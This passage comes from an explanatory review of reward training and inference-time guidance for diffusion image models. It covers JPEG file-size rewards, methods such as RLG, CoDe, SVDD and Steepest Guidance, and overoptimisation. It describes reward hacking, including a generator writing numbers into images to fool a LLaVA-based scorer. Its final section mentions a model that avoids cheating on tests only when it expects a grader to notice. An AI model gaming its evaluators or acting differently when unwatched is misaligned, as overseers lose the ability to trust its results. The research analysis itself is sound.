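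A learned reward with its demographic information removed is a closer control for the original reward than JPEG file size is. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) filters CLIP-based rewards this way, finding the directions in the reward's internal features that predict perceived race and gender and removing them before computing the score. On two versions of Stable Diffusion, this restored most of the variety in race and gender that preference training had removed, while preserving picture quality and the match to the prompt. Two runs that differ only in this filter are easier to compare than a run with HPS and a run with a reward for smoothness.

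## Changing file size while sampling, 2025 and 2026

The bias study changed pictures by adjusting a frozen generator's starting noise. Other groups have also left the weights unchanged, but they changed file size itself by intervening in the sampling steps. If this works well enough, people who want smaller files won't need reward training.

### Mixing the outputs of two models

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, go only part of the way. They start from a model that someone has already trained on a reward and let the user choose how strongly that training shows. Their method, Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG), runs the trained model alongside the reference model. At every sampling step both networks predict a velocity for the same noisy picture, and the sampler follows the mixture

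v = (1 − w)·v_ref + w·v_RL

A strength of w = 0 gives the reference model, and w = 1 gives the trained one. Above 1, the sampler extrapolates past the trained model, in the direction from the reference model to the trained one. LoRA scaling also lets the user set the strength, but it scales the learned weights and runs only one network. RLG works with any trained model and its reference, whatever the training method, and takes about twice the compute per step.

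The setting has a neat interpretation. Suppose training reached the exact optimum under a KL penalty, where p_RL is proportional to p_ref·exp(r/β). Then

p_ref^(1−w) · p_RL^w ∝ p_ref · exp(w·r/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/w. In the earlier example with three sorts of picture, a model trained at β = 20 kB and run at w = 2 would behave like one trained at 10 kB, with 58% near-blank pictures. At w = 0.5 it would behave like one trained at 40 kB, and its files would average 73 kB instead of 58.

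Jin and colleagues checked this on a one-dimensional flow model with two humps, and the samples closely matched the predicted curves. They acknowledge that the derivation needs a model trained to this optimum. The DDPO checkpoints don't meet that condition because they were trained without a KL penalty, so there is no β to divide. Even with a model at the right optimum, the mixture might not sample from the intended distribution, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying. RLG does the latter at every step.

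### File size at different strengths

Jin and colleagues tested file size on the two checkpoints that Black released, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference model. At each strength, they made four pictures for each of 45 animals, using 20 sampling steps per picture. They divided each JPEG's size by the size of the reference model's JPEG for the same prompt and averaged the ratios. A value above 1 means larger files than the reference model's.

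| Strength w | Ratio, trained for large files | Ratio, trained for small files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 1.6 | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| 2.2 | – | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 1.37 | – |

Up to w = 1, the change in file size is roughly proportional to the strength, as a user would want. Above that, the two checkpoints behave differently. The one for small files cut file size by 55% as trained and by 82% at w = 1.6, and raising w beyond 1.6 made almost no further difference. If the reference pictures averaged 100 kB, a blank picture would be about 5% of their size, so the average picture, at 17%, probably still had something in it.

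With the checkpoint for large files, the ratio peaked at 1.43 and then fell. In theory, the average reward under exponential reweighting can only rise with w, so unless the fall was due to chance, the sampler was no longer drawing from the predicted distribution by w = 3. A likely cause is that a large w produces noisy pictures unlike any that either network saw in training.

The table also doesn't show how the animals in the images changed, because Jin and colleagues measured only file size on this task. For the legible-text task, they measured the accuracy of the lettering and an aesthetic score. Raising w from 1 to 2.8 increased accuracy from 88.6% to 93.0% but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.20 to 5.00, compared with 5.40 for the untrained model.

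### Two checkpoint names the wrong way round

The appendix to the RLG paper describes *ddpo-compressibility* as the model trained to produce larger files and *ddpo-incompressibility* as the one trained to produce smaller files, the reverse of Black's definitions.

Jin and colleagues most likely swapped the checkpoints' names when they wrote the appendix. If the appendix were right, the measured ratios would mean that a checkpoint Black trained to shrink files enlarged them by 35%, and that the one trained to enlarge them shrank them by more than half. The sizes of the two effects also fit a swap, since the compressibility checkpoint had three times as much training as the other and the reduction in file size is the larger change. The results don't depend on the names, because they come from the files themselves.

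"Compression ratio" normally means the uncompressed size divided by the compressed size, as in the 4× of Clark and colleagues, so a higher ratio means a smaller file. In the RLG paper, a higher ratio means a larger file, which is an easy mistake to make with this terminology. The guide to Bytedance's library and the "incompression" reward in the bias study contain similar confusions, making three cases among the few groups that have used this reward.

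### Choosing among continuations

Search does not require further training of the generator. In the simplest form, best-of-N, the generator makes N pictures for a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. In the three-picture example, the smallest of ten files would be a near-blank picture 10% of the time, a plain one 90% and a detailed one less than 1%. These shares are close to those of the KL-penalised optimum at β = 20 kB.

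Best-of-N sampling is safe but weak because keeping one of N pictures can multiply the probability of any particular picture by at most N. With N = 100, a picture of static that the generator makes once in a million attempts would appear at most once in ten thousand.

To go further, a program can select before the picture is finished. It makes several continuations of a noisy picture, estimates the final reward of each, discards all but the best and carries on from there. The ideal basis for this choice is the expected reward of the pictures that a noisy picture xₜ could still become. Computing it would take many complete runs, so the usual shortcut is to score the network's current estimate x̂₀ of the clean picture:

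E[ r(x₀) | xₜ ] ≈ r(x̂₀)

This shortcut overestimates the reward for small files early in a run, because x̂₀ is still blurred and a blurred image makes a smaller file. Blur that differs between candidates can also change their ranking, so a candidate may win because its final image is less certain and its estimate therefore blurrier.

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), a 2024 method, selects in this way after every sampling step. Controlled denoising, introduced in *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), selects less often. It runs each of N candidates for a block of B steps before comparing them. It is equivalent to SVDD when B = 1 and to best-of-N when a single block covers the whole run.

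Singh and colleagues tested all three on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sampling steps and a reward that was higher for smaller JPEG files. The scores below are relative to the unguided model. CMMD measures the distance between guided and unguided pictures in CLIP features, and text match is the CLIP score.

| Method | Candidates | Steps per block | Reward | CMMD | Text match | Upper bound on KL |
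|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 500 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| CoDe | 20 | 5 | 1.54 | 12.8 | 0.97 | 205 |
| CoDe | 40 | 5 | 1.65 | 32.7 | 0.95 | 271 |
| SVDD | 40 | 1 | 1.83 | 61.8 | 0.88 | 1,357 |

SVDD has the highest reward and the worst match to the prompt. CoDe gains about a fifth less reward than SVDD but keeps more than half of the prompt match that SVDD loses. Doubling CoDe's candidates from 20 to 40 raised the reward by 0.11 but made CMMD two and a half times as large.

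### A divergence that nobody measured

The last column of the table comes from a formula, because the true KL divergence between two sets of large pictures is out of reach. With T sampling steps, Singh and colleagues use the bound

KL ≤ (log N − (N − 1)/N) · T/B

The bracketed term is the most that one choice among N candidates can add to the divergence, and T/B is the number of choices. The formula does not depend on the reward or the pictures. A program that picked among 40 candidates at random would have the same bound as CoDe, even though its true divergence would be zero because random picking leaves the generator's distribution unchanged.

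This matters for one of the main claims about CoDe, that it matches SVDD's reward with less than half of the KL divergence. The claim refers to a version of the test in which sampling starts from a partly noised reference picture and runs for only 400 steps. At the settings Singh and colleagues chose, 40 candidates for CoDe and 7 for SVDD, the formula gives 217 for CoDe and 435 for SVDD. The rewards were close but not equal, at 1.34 and 1.48. Singh and colleagues also found the bound loose in a two-dimensional toy problem, particularly for SVDD. The measured columns are better evidence for CoDe, since its pictures stayed closer to the originals and to their prompts.

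### Overoptimisation with frozen weights

In the runs that began from a reference picture, Singh and colleagues also increased the number of SVDD candidates per step to 20, 30, 40 and 100. This produced degenerate images that had a high file-size reward and kept roughly the colours of the reference picture, but no longer looked like natural pictures or showed what the prompt described.

The search changed only the choice of noise, not the weights of Stable Diffusion. Each choice favours a continuation with slightly less detail, and the next set of candidates starts from there. A single choice among 20 candidates can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 20, but 400 choices in a row can multiply it by up to 20^400, so the search can reach pictures that the generator would in practice never make by itself.

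The toy problem also showed the other familiar symptom, collapse. When the highest rewards lay far from the data, separate runs of SVDD ended in almost the same place. The generated points had a variance of about 0.0001, while each cluster in the data had a variance of 4.

Freezing the network does not prevent reward hacking when a search makes hundreds of choices by file size alone. Singh and colleagues present search partly as a way to avoid the reward hacking that they associate with training, but their own search produced degenerate pictures, and they warn in closing that such methods are prone to overoptimisation. Making fewer choices, or choosing among fewer candidates, limits the damage.

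### Why an estimated gradient did not help

Most of the computation in search goes to candidates that are discarded. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) try to reduce this waste by nudging every candidate along the gradient of the reward before selecting. With an aesthetic predictor, which has a gradient, their method UniCoDe reached 1.61 times the unguided model's reward, while CoDe with 40 candidates reached 1.19 times and took more than four times as long.

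For JPEG size, they had to estimate the gradient from the reward alone. The program adds a small random change ε to the noisy picture, subtracts the same change from it, and compares the two rewards:

∇r(x) ≈ average of [ r(x + σε) − r(x − σε) ] / (2σ) · ε

Each comparison measures how the reward changes along only one random direction, and Stable Diffusion's compact representation has 16,384 dimensions. Even if the reward were smooth, an estimate from 50 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. Goyal and colleagues tried up to 50 directions and found that the estimates were still noisy.

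| Method | Reward | Text match | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1 |
| CoDe, 4 candidates | 1.68 | 1.004 | 5 |
| CoDe, 40 candidates | 3.22 | 0.982 | 46 |
| UniCoDe, 35 candidates | 3.22 | 0.980 | 239 |

UniCoDe took five times as long as CoDe to reach the same reward, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that plain selection is more practical here. The figures come from only 40 pictures, ten each of a monkey, a llama, a wolf and a butterfly. CoDe's reward with 40 candidates is about twice what the CoDe paper reports, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. In this small test, four candidates gave a large gain with no loss of text match.

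### Steepest Guidance

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, found a cheaper way to get a direction from a black-box reward. At a guided step, the program makes k quick guesses y₁ to y_k at how the current noisy picture xₜ might turn out. It measures the reward rᵢ of each guess and adds a push to the sampler's next step:

push = λ·σₜ² · average of [ (rᵢ − bᵢ)·∇ log p(yᵢ | xₜ) ]

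Here σₜ is the sampler's noise level, λ sets the strength, and bᵢ is the average reward of the other guesses. This is DDPO's score-function estimator, but with the gradient taken with respect to the noisy picture instead of the network's weights. The gradient of the log probability comes from the network, so the reward does not have to be differentiable.

The reward is minus the JPEG size in bytes at quality 95, divided by 10,000. Suppose four guesses take 120, 140, 150 and 150 kB. Their rewards are −12, −14, −15 and −15, and subtracting the average of the other three from each gives about 2.7, 0, −1.3 and −1.3. The push moves the noisy picture towards states from which the 120 kB outcome is more likely and the two 150 kB outcomes less likely.

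Most earlier methods of this type aim for the exact KL-penalised optimum. That requires the logarithm of an average of exponentiated rewards, and estimating this from a few guesses gives a biased result. Steepest Guidance instead follows the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest at each moment. Its estimate of that direction is unbiased if the guesses are exact samples, but in practice they are approximate. They come from a separate fast network for FLUX.1-dev and from a one-step estimate of the clean picture for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

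The table shows the published rewards converted to kilobytes, each averaged over 32 pictures. The DOIT method estimates the exact optimum from the same kind of guesses.

| Model | Prompt | Unguided | DOIT | SVDD | Steepest Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Lion | 143.5 kB | 141.7 kB | 135.4 kB | 52.5 kB |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Tokyo street | 163.5 kB | 159.8 kB | 156.0 kB | 46.1 kB |
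| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Mountain lake | 117.6 kB | 114.1 kB | 109.8 kB | 42.1 kB |
| FLUX.1-dev | Lion | 82.6 kB | 76.1 kB | 65.9 kB | 46.8 kB |
| FLUX.1-dev | Tokyo street | 81.2 kB | 71.5 kB | 63.5 kB | 51.3 kB |
| FLUX.1-dev | Mountain lake | 77.8 kB | 68.3 kB | 55.4 kB | 46.6 kB |

Steepest Guidance cut file size by 63% to 72% on Stable Diffusion and by 37% to 43% on FLUX, far more than either alternative. SVDD looks much weaker here than in the CoDe experiments, probably in part because it had a smaller budget. Takakura and colleagues guided about ten steps per picture, with four guesses at each. If SVDD had the same budget, it made about ten choices among four candidates, whereas Singh and colleagues gave it 500 choices among 40.

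Takakura and colleagues tried six values of the strength λ, from 10 to 100, for each prompt and model, and on Stable Diffusion they selected 100 for all three prompts. This is the top of the range, which suggests that a higher λ would have shrunk the files further. They also prove that, under ideal guidance, the KL divergence along the sampling path equals λ/2 times the gain in reward. For the lion on Stable Diffusion, the gain of 9.1 units at λ = 100 would imply a divergence of about 455, higher than the bound for CoDe with 40 candidates. The tables include no measure of whether the compressed pictures still showed a lion.

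A regularised version of the method adds a pull back towards the reference model. In a test that rewarded blue pictures, its results matched the prompt better at the same blueness, but Takakura and colleagues did not make this comparison for file size. Their method can also be risk-averse, raising the average reward of the worst half of a batch instead of the whole batch. Noise-trajectory search, another option for black-box rewards, treats the noise added at each step as a series of choices that a program can vary and improve.

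### Early steps or late ones

The two groups disagree about when to intervene. Takakura and colleagues guided only the first 10 of 50 steps on FLUX and the first 50 of 160 on Stable Diffusion, reasoning that file size depends on a picture's overall structure, which forms early. Singh and colleagues expected fine texture to matter more, and they got higher rewards when they searched more intensively in the second half of a run than in the first. Selecting at every step in the second half and every five steps in the first gave a reward of 1.76, and the reverse gave 1.69.

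Both can be right, since an empty background depends on layout and smooth fur depends on texture. The difference that Singh and colleagues found is small, and their search was active in both halves throughout. This difference may also come from their shortcut for scoring candidates, which uses an estimated picture that is too blurred in the early steps for its file size to be reliable. Steepest Guidance on Stable Diffusion relies on a similar estimate, yet it achieved large reductions in file size from early steps alone.

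### What each approach costs

The methods can be roughly compared by how many times they run the network. Black's compressibility checkpoint took 15,360 pictures of 50 steps each, or 768,000 runs for sampling. If training on those steps takes three times as much computation as sampling them, the total is equivalent to about 3 million runs. The table leaves out the extra runs usually needed to follow a prompt closely, and its figures are based on the assumption that each guess in Steepest Guidance takes one run.

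| Method | Runs before the first picture | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO checkpoint | About 3 million | 50 |
| RLG with that checkpoint | About 3 million | 40, for 20 steps |
| CoDe or SVDD, 40 candidates | None | 20,000 |
| Steepest Guidance, Stable Diffusion | Trials to choose λ | About 200 |

Training takes less total computation than CoDe with 40 candidates after about 150 pictures, and less than Steepest Guidance after about 20,000. SVDD and CoDe run the network equally often, but SVDD decodes and measures 20,000 estimated pictures for each finished one, compared with 4,000 for CoDe. These figures compare computation at whatever reward each method reached, and no published experiment has run them all to the same file size.

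Search clearly takes less compute than training for a handful of pictures, or when the reward changes from one day to the next. A service that makes the same kind of picture all day would do better to train. Both methods can overoptimise, but this is easier to undo with search, because a search that goes too far spoils only one picture and the next can use fewer candidates or a smaller λ. An overtrained checkpoint spoils every picture until someone goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

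## Comparison with learned rewards that can be fooled

A program can measure a JPEG's file size exactly, but counting the animals in a picture takes judgement. In 2023, Black and colleagues used neural networks to judge the pictures when they trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO on prompts of the form "n animals". The reward was meant to be higher when the picture matched the prompt, but the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One published picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

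### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Two models produced the reward. LLaVA, a vision-language model, received the picture with a question such as "what is happening in this image?" and wrote a short description. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, then compared the description with the prompt. It represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. With u₁ to uₘ for the m words of the prompt and vⱼ for the words of the description, the reward is

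r = (1/m)·Σ maxⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum runs over the words of the prompt. Each prompt word counts according to its closest match in the description, and extra words in the description cost nothing.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA outputs "a group of turtles". If the best match for "six" has a similarity of 0.5 and the best match for "turtles" 0.9, the reward is their average, 0.7. If LLaVA outputs "six turtles", the reward is 1. BERTScore compares only the two texts, so an image of eight turtles with the word "six" above them gets the same reward as an image of six turtles if LLaVA outputs "six turtles" for both.

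Text that misleads a vision model in this way is called a typographic attack. The generator probably learned to add text because that was easier than drawing the right number of animals. Drawing exactly six turtles requires getting the layout of the whole picture right, while rough lettering takes up only one strip of it. Once a few pictures with letter-like shapes had scored above the average for their prompt, DDPO made the denoising steps that produced them more likely. The spelling only had to be good enough for LLaVA to read. Black and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

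Clark and colleagues deliberately trained an image generator to fool a scoring model. Their prompts named one animal, such as a mouse, but the reward rose with an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The trained generator mostly kept the mouse's shape but gave it a cat-like texture. No picture can fool a JPEG encoder about file size, because the reward is the number of bytes the encoder produces.

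### Prompts that start with no successes

In a second experiment with the LLaVA reward, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Before training, the model never produced a correct picture for "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient can only reinforce what the generator already does sometimes, so they argue that this prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone.

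The generator's pictures of dolphins improved because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Reinforcing a successful picture of another animal on a bike also changes how it draws dolphins. The improvement extended to activities outside the training prompts, such as taking an exam.

Black and colleagues did not test the dolphin prompt on its own, but their argument is plausible. LLaVA would describe several images of dolphins without bikes in slightly different words, so their rewards would still differ slightly. DDPO's normalisation would enlarge these accidental differences to the usual size. Training would then favour images for the wording of their descriptions, which has little to do with bikes.

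File size gives a usable reward signal for every prompt from the start of training, whatever the image shows. Success at optimizing file size is therefore weak evidence that a method can teach a generator to do something it has never done.

Nearly all the pictures in the activity experiment also became more cartoon-like, although the reward had no term for style. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may show animals doing household chores mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was adapting to its scorer even while the pictures improved. Scoring photographic and cartoon versions of the same scenes with LLaVA would have helped to separate the two explanations.

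### Wrong measurements and missing ones

Misspelled numbers and static can both earn a high reward for a useless picture, but the errors lie in different places. Write r for the reward, q for the quantity it is supposed to measure, and u for the value of the picture to its user, all on a common scale. The gap between value and reward then splits into two parts:

u − r = (u − q) + (q − r)

The term q − r is the measurement error. In the counting experiment it was large, because LLaVA's description could earn full marks for a picture with the wrong number of animals. For file size it is always zero, so the whole gap is u − q, which covers everything else people want from a picture, such as a recognisable animal.

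The two errors need different remedies. A scorer that counted animals and ignored lettering would remove the incentive to write the number. Preventing static requires another term in the objective or a limit on how far training goes, because no improvement in measuring file size would remove the incentive to make it.

A learned reward can have both errors at once. The aesthetic predictor measured beauty wrongly when it gave an ugly meme about the same score as a beautiful painting, but even a perfect measure of beauty would not reflect whether the picture showed the requested animal. Learned rewards can also contain preferences nobody asked for, such as the racial preferences in the bias study.

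A scoring model learns from a limited set of images and is less reliable on images unlike them. Reinforcement learning moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, including images the model overrates, so training tends to make scoring errors worse.

### One picture for every prompt

Clark and colleagues describe the collapse of DRaFT under the aesthetic reward as reward hacking. They attribute it to a deficiency in the reward, and consider fast training methods useful partly for exposing such deficiencies quickly.

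A learned reward can be deficient even if it measures beauty perfectly, because a generator can maximise its average reward by repeating the best picture. Variety is a property of a set of pictures, so a score for a single picture cannot include it.

This may explain why one of the remedies that Clark and colleagues tried failed. They applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, which switches off a random share of the network's units each time it scores a picture. A picture that exploits a quirk of one reduced network might then score badly on the next. The generator collapsed even at a dropout rate of 0.95. Averaging over many such networks still scores each picture on its own, and some picture still has the highest average.

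Clark and colleagues also added a term that rewarded differences between pictures in the same batch. To save computation, they compared the batch with itself in reverse order, so in a batch of four they compared the first picture with the fourth and the second with the third. They measured difference either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a distance based on the features that a vision network extracts. A large weight on the LPIPS term increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised. They considered neither version satisfactory.

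Image generators can produce similar pictures even without reward training. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell. In sets of four pictures per prompt, both averaged about 2.0 out of 4 on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. A claim that reward training caused collapse therefore needs a measurement of the generator before training, and it is stronger if the pictures have also become similar across different prompts.

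### A separate reward for each denoising step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for a cause of overoptimisation in the training method. Where DDPO uses the finished picture's reward for every step, their alternative, temporal diffusion policy optimization (TDPO), gives each step a reward of its own:

Tₜ = r(x₀) − r̂(xₜ)

Here r̂ is the output of a small network, the critic, which learns to predict the final reward from the noisy picture xₜ. If the finished picture scores 6.5 and the critic predicted 6.1 at some step, the reward for that step is 0.4. This is in effect an advantage with a different baseline at each step. TDPO also updates the weights after each denoising step, so it makes 100 updates per epoch (one cycle of sampling and training), compared with 2 in the standard DDPO code used in the paper.

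Zhang and colleagues measured overoptimisation by training on one reward and scoring the pictures with another, as Clark and colleagues had done with HPSv2 and PickScore. Black and colleagues had done a smaller check, training on the preference predictor ImageReward and tracking the aesthetic score. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", that score dropped within 25,000 scored pictures.

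When Zhang and colleagues trained on the aesthetic reward, TDPO scored higher on ImageReward than DDPO or AlignProp at the same aesthetic score. In the example pictures, all with aesthetic scores near 7, AlignProp drew everything in one painting style, and DDPO produced similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even for prompts such as "shark" and "fish". Raising DDPO's updates to 100 per epoch made it learn faster but worsened its overoptimisation, so frequent updates alone do not explain TDPO's advantage.

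Another version, TDPO-R, resets part of the critic every ten epochs. Some units in the critic were dormant, meaning their output was always zero. Resetting the active units reduced overoptimisation more than a KL penalty did, whereas resetting the dormant units made overoptimisation worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active units fit pictures from early in training too closely. The experiment is much weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effects of the resets.

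TDPO would need some adaptation to train on file size, because its critic reuses the reward model's image feature extractor and the JPEG reward has no such network. The choice of features matters, since training on HPSv2 went much worse when the critic used the aesthetic predictor's features.

### Training on the results of a search

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, combined reward training with the kind of search described in the previous section. Their method, DAV, alternates between two stages. In the first, the sampler makes several candidates at each denoising step and picks one at random, with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. When the reward has no gradient, the weight of a candidate xₜ₋₁ is

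w = exp( γᵗ⁻¹·r(x̂₀)/α )

where x̂₀ is the estimate of the clean picture, α sets the strength of the reward, and γ is a discount of 0.9. In a run of 50 steps, the discount multiplies the reward by only 0.006 at the start, when the estimate is still very blurred, and by 1 at the last step. In the other stage, the network trains to make the chosen chains of draws more likely, and the next search starts from the updated network.

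Lee and colleagues argue that this training method should preserve variety because of the direction in which it measures KL divergence. The loss is large when the network gives a low probability to something the search found, so the network has to cover all the kinds of picture in the results. But each search starts from the current generator, so many rounds of perfect learning without a further penalty would still lead to collapse, as in Fan and colleagues' analysis. A variant called DAV-KL adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

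The comparison of the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic reward and 40 animal prompts. Variety in the table is the average LPIPS distance between pictures across all prompts.

| Method | Epochs | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| DDPO | 100 | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 18 |
| DDPO | 300 | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 54 |
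| DDPO | 400 | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 72 |
| DDPO | 500 | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 90 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | 400 | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 83 |
| TDPO | 100 | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 | – |
| DRaFT | 42 | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2 |
| DAV | 100 | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 82 |
| DAV-KL | 100 | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 99 |

The DDPO rows show overoptimisation developing. ImageReward rose slightly over the first 100 epochs, then fell. Between epochs 400 and 500 it dropped by 0.72, while the aesthetic score, which was the training reward, hardly changed.

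For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues used DDPO's results from epoch 400, which they describe as the last checkpoint before overoptimisation. ImageReward had already fallen from 0.96 to 0.28 by then, so DDPO looks worse on that measure than it would at an earlier checkpoint. However, DAV-KL's advantage does not depend on this choice. At a slightly higher aesthetic score than DDPO's at epoch 400, DAV-KL had a much better ImageReward score and more variety. DDPO's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1 in ImageReward over three runs.

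TDPO's results only partly matched what its developers had reported. It had a better ImageReward score than DDPO at a similar aesthetic score, but its images were the least varied in the table. The search seems essential to DAV, because the aesthetic score did not improve when Lee and colleagues reweighted the generator's ordinary samples instead.

DAV-KL was also trained on both file-size rewards. After 6 epochs it had a higher reward than DDPO after 100, using about half the computation (14.3 GPU hours compared with 28.7). In the example images from training for small files, DAV-KL kept only the main parts of each animal, while DDPO left some background texture. In those from training for large files, DAV-KL's animals were easier to recognise than DDPO's, even though its reward was higher.

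These examples suggest that images can reach a large file-size reward without losing the animal as early as they did with DDPO. However, Lee and colleagues do not report variety or ImageReward for the file-size runs. DAV-KL also penalizes departures from the original model, which standard DDPO does not, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the search from that of the penalty.

### File size as a sign of lost detail

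JPEG size can also help detect damage from a different reward. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by backpropagation on several learned rewards. They then measured the JPEG size of the generated images, but did not use it as a reward in any run.

They expected training on the CLIP score to remove detail, because a detailed picture contains much that a short prompt does not mention. Ba and colleagues describe this with an approximation from information theory:

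CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t)·I(v) )

I(t) is the amount of information in the prompt, I(v) the amount in the picture, and I(v; t) the amount they share. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain picture with 9 units, 6 of them shared, scores 6/√90 = 0.63. A richer picture with 25 units, 7 of them shared, scores 7/√250 = 0.44, although it covers more of the prompt.

The formula is only a rough model, because CLIP does not compute these quantities, but Ba and colleagues have some evidence for the effect. When they used a language model to enrich the prompts, the pictures' aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78, but their CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326.

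They designed two rewards to avoid the problem. ICT measures how much of the prompt a picture contains, without penalising additional detail, and HP predicts human preference from the picture alone. ICT-HP is the product of the two. The last column of the table shows how often, over 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the trained model's picture to the untrained model's.

| Generator | JPEG size | Aesthetic score | GenEval | Preferred to the untrained model |
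|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, untrained | 313.1 | 6.293 | 0.69 | – |
| Trained on CLIP | 280.0 | 5.175 | 0.13 | – |
| Trained on ICT | 321.4 | 6.285 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Trained on ICT-HP | 330.2 | 6.300 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Trained on HP | 334.9 | 6.448 | – | 71% |
| FLUX.1-dev, for comparison | 270.6 | 6.436 | – | – |

Ba and colleagues call the size measure "JPEG compressibility" and give no unit. They treat higher values as a sign of more detail, so the numbers are presumably file sizes.

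Training on CLIP reduced file size by 11%. It also ruined the match between picture and prompt, which the CLIP score is supposed to measure. The GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Clark and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2023, when training on CLIP similarity raised the score but eventually degraded the pictures.

Among the three versions of the generator trained with the new rewards, larger files went with higher human preference. Three versions of one generator are too few to establish a general relation, and FLUX.1-dev is a clear exception, with smaller files than the ruined generator but an aesthetic score among the highest. File size can show that a particular generator has lost detail since training began, but it cannot rank different generators by quality.

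File size is also a weak warning sign, since it fell by only 11% while the GenEval score fell by four fifths. It is informative only while the reward does not include it. In a run that rewarded large files, static would look like a large gain in detail.

### Whether static counts as reward hacking

Black and colleagues present static and the misspelled numbers together as examples of reward exploitation. They describe a model as exploiting a reward when it scores highly but has moved too far from the original generator to be useful. Static fits this description because the prompts named animals, and the experimenters chose their example pictures from checkpoints that still drew animals. Zhang and colleagues likewise count overfitting to handcrafted rewards as overoptimisation, which they treat as another name for reward hacking.

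The result is arguably not a hack, because the reward measured exactly what its formula specified and noise was the predictable optimum. Calling it a hack blames the training for a result caused by the choice of objective.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke (2026) defines reward hacking as actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. His example is a well-known program for a boat-racing game, which circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The game counted those points correctly, so an accurate score does not rule out reward hacking.

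Whether static counts as a hack then depends on what the experimenters wanted. Black and colleagues evidently wanted detailed pictures of animals, so static was a hack in their experiment. It would be a success for someone only testing whether new training code can raise file size.

Meinke separates reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. The boat program hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. The same is true of Stable Diffusion, whose inputs (a prompt, a step number and a noisy picture) contain no information about the reward or LLaVA. The misspelled numbers appeared because the training rule strengthened whatever had preceded high scores.

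The difference affects how easily people can find the fault. Meinke gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because it predicts that a grader would notice. Such a model may behave badly when it predicts no supervision. A generator that has learned to write "sixx" above its turtles cannot detect whether anyone is scoring the picture, so it will do the same in ordinary use, and people can see it in a few samples.
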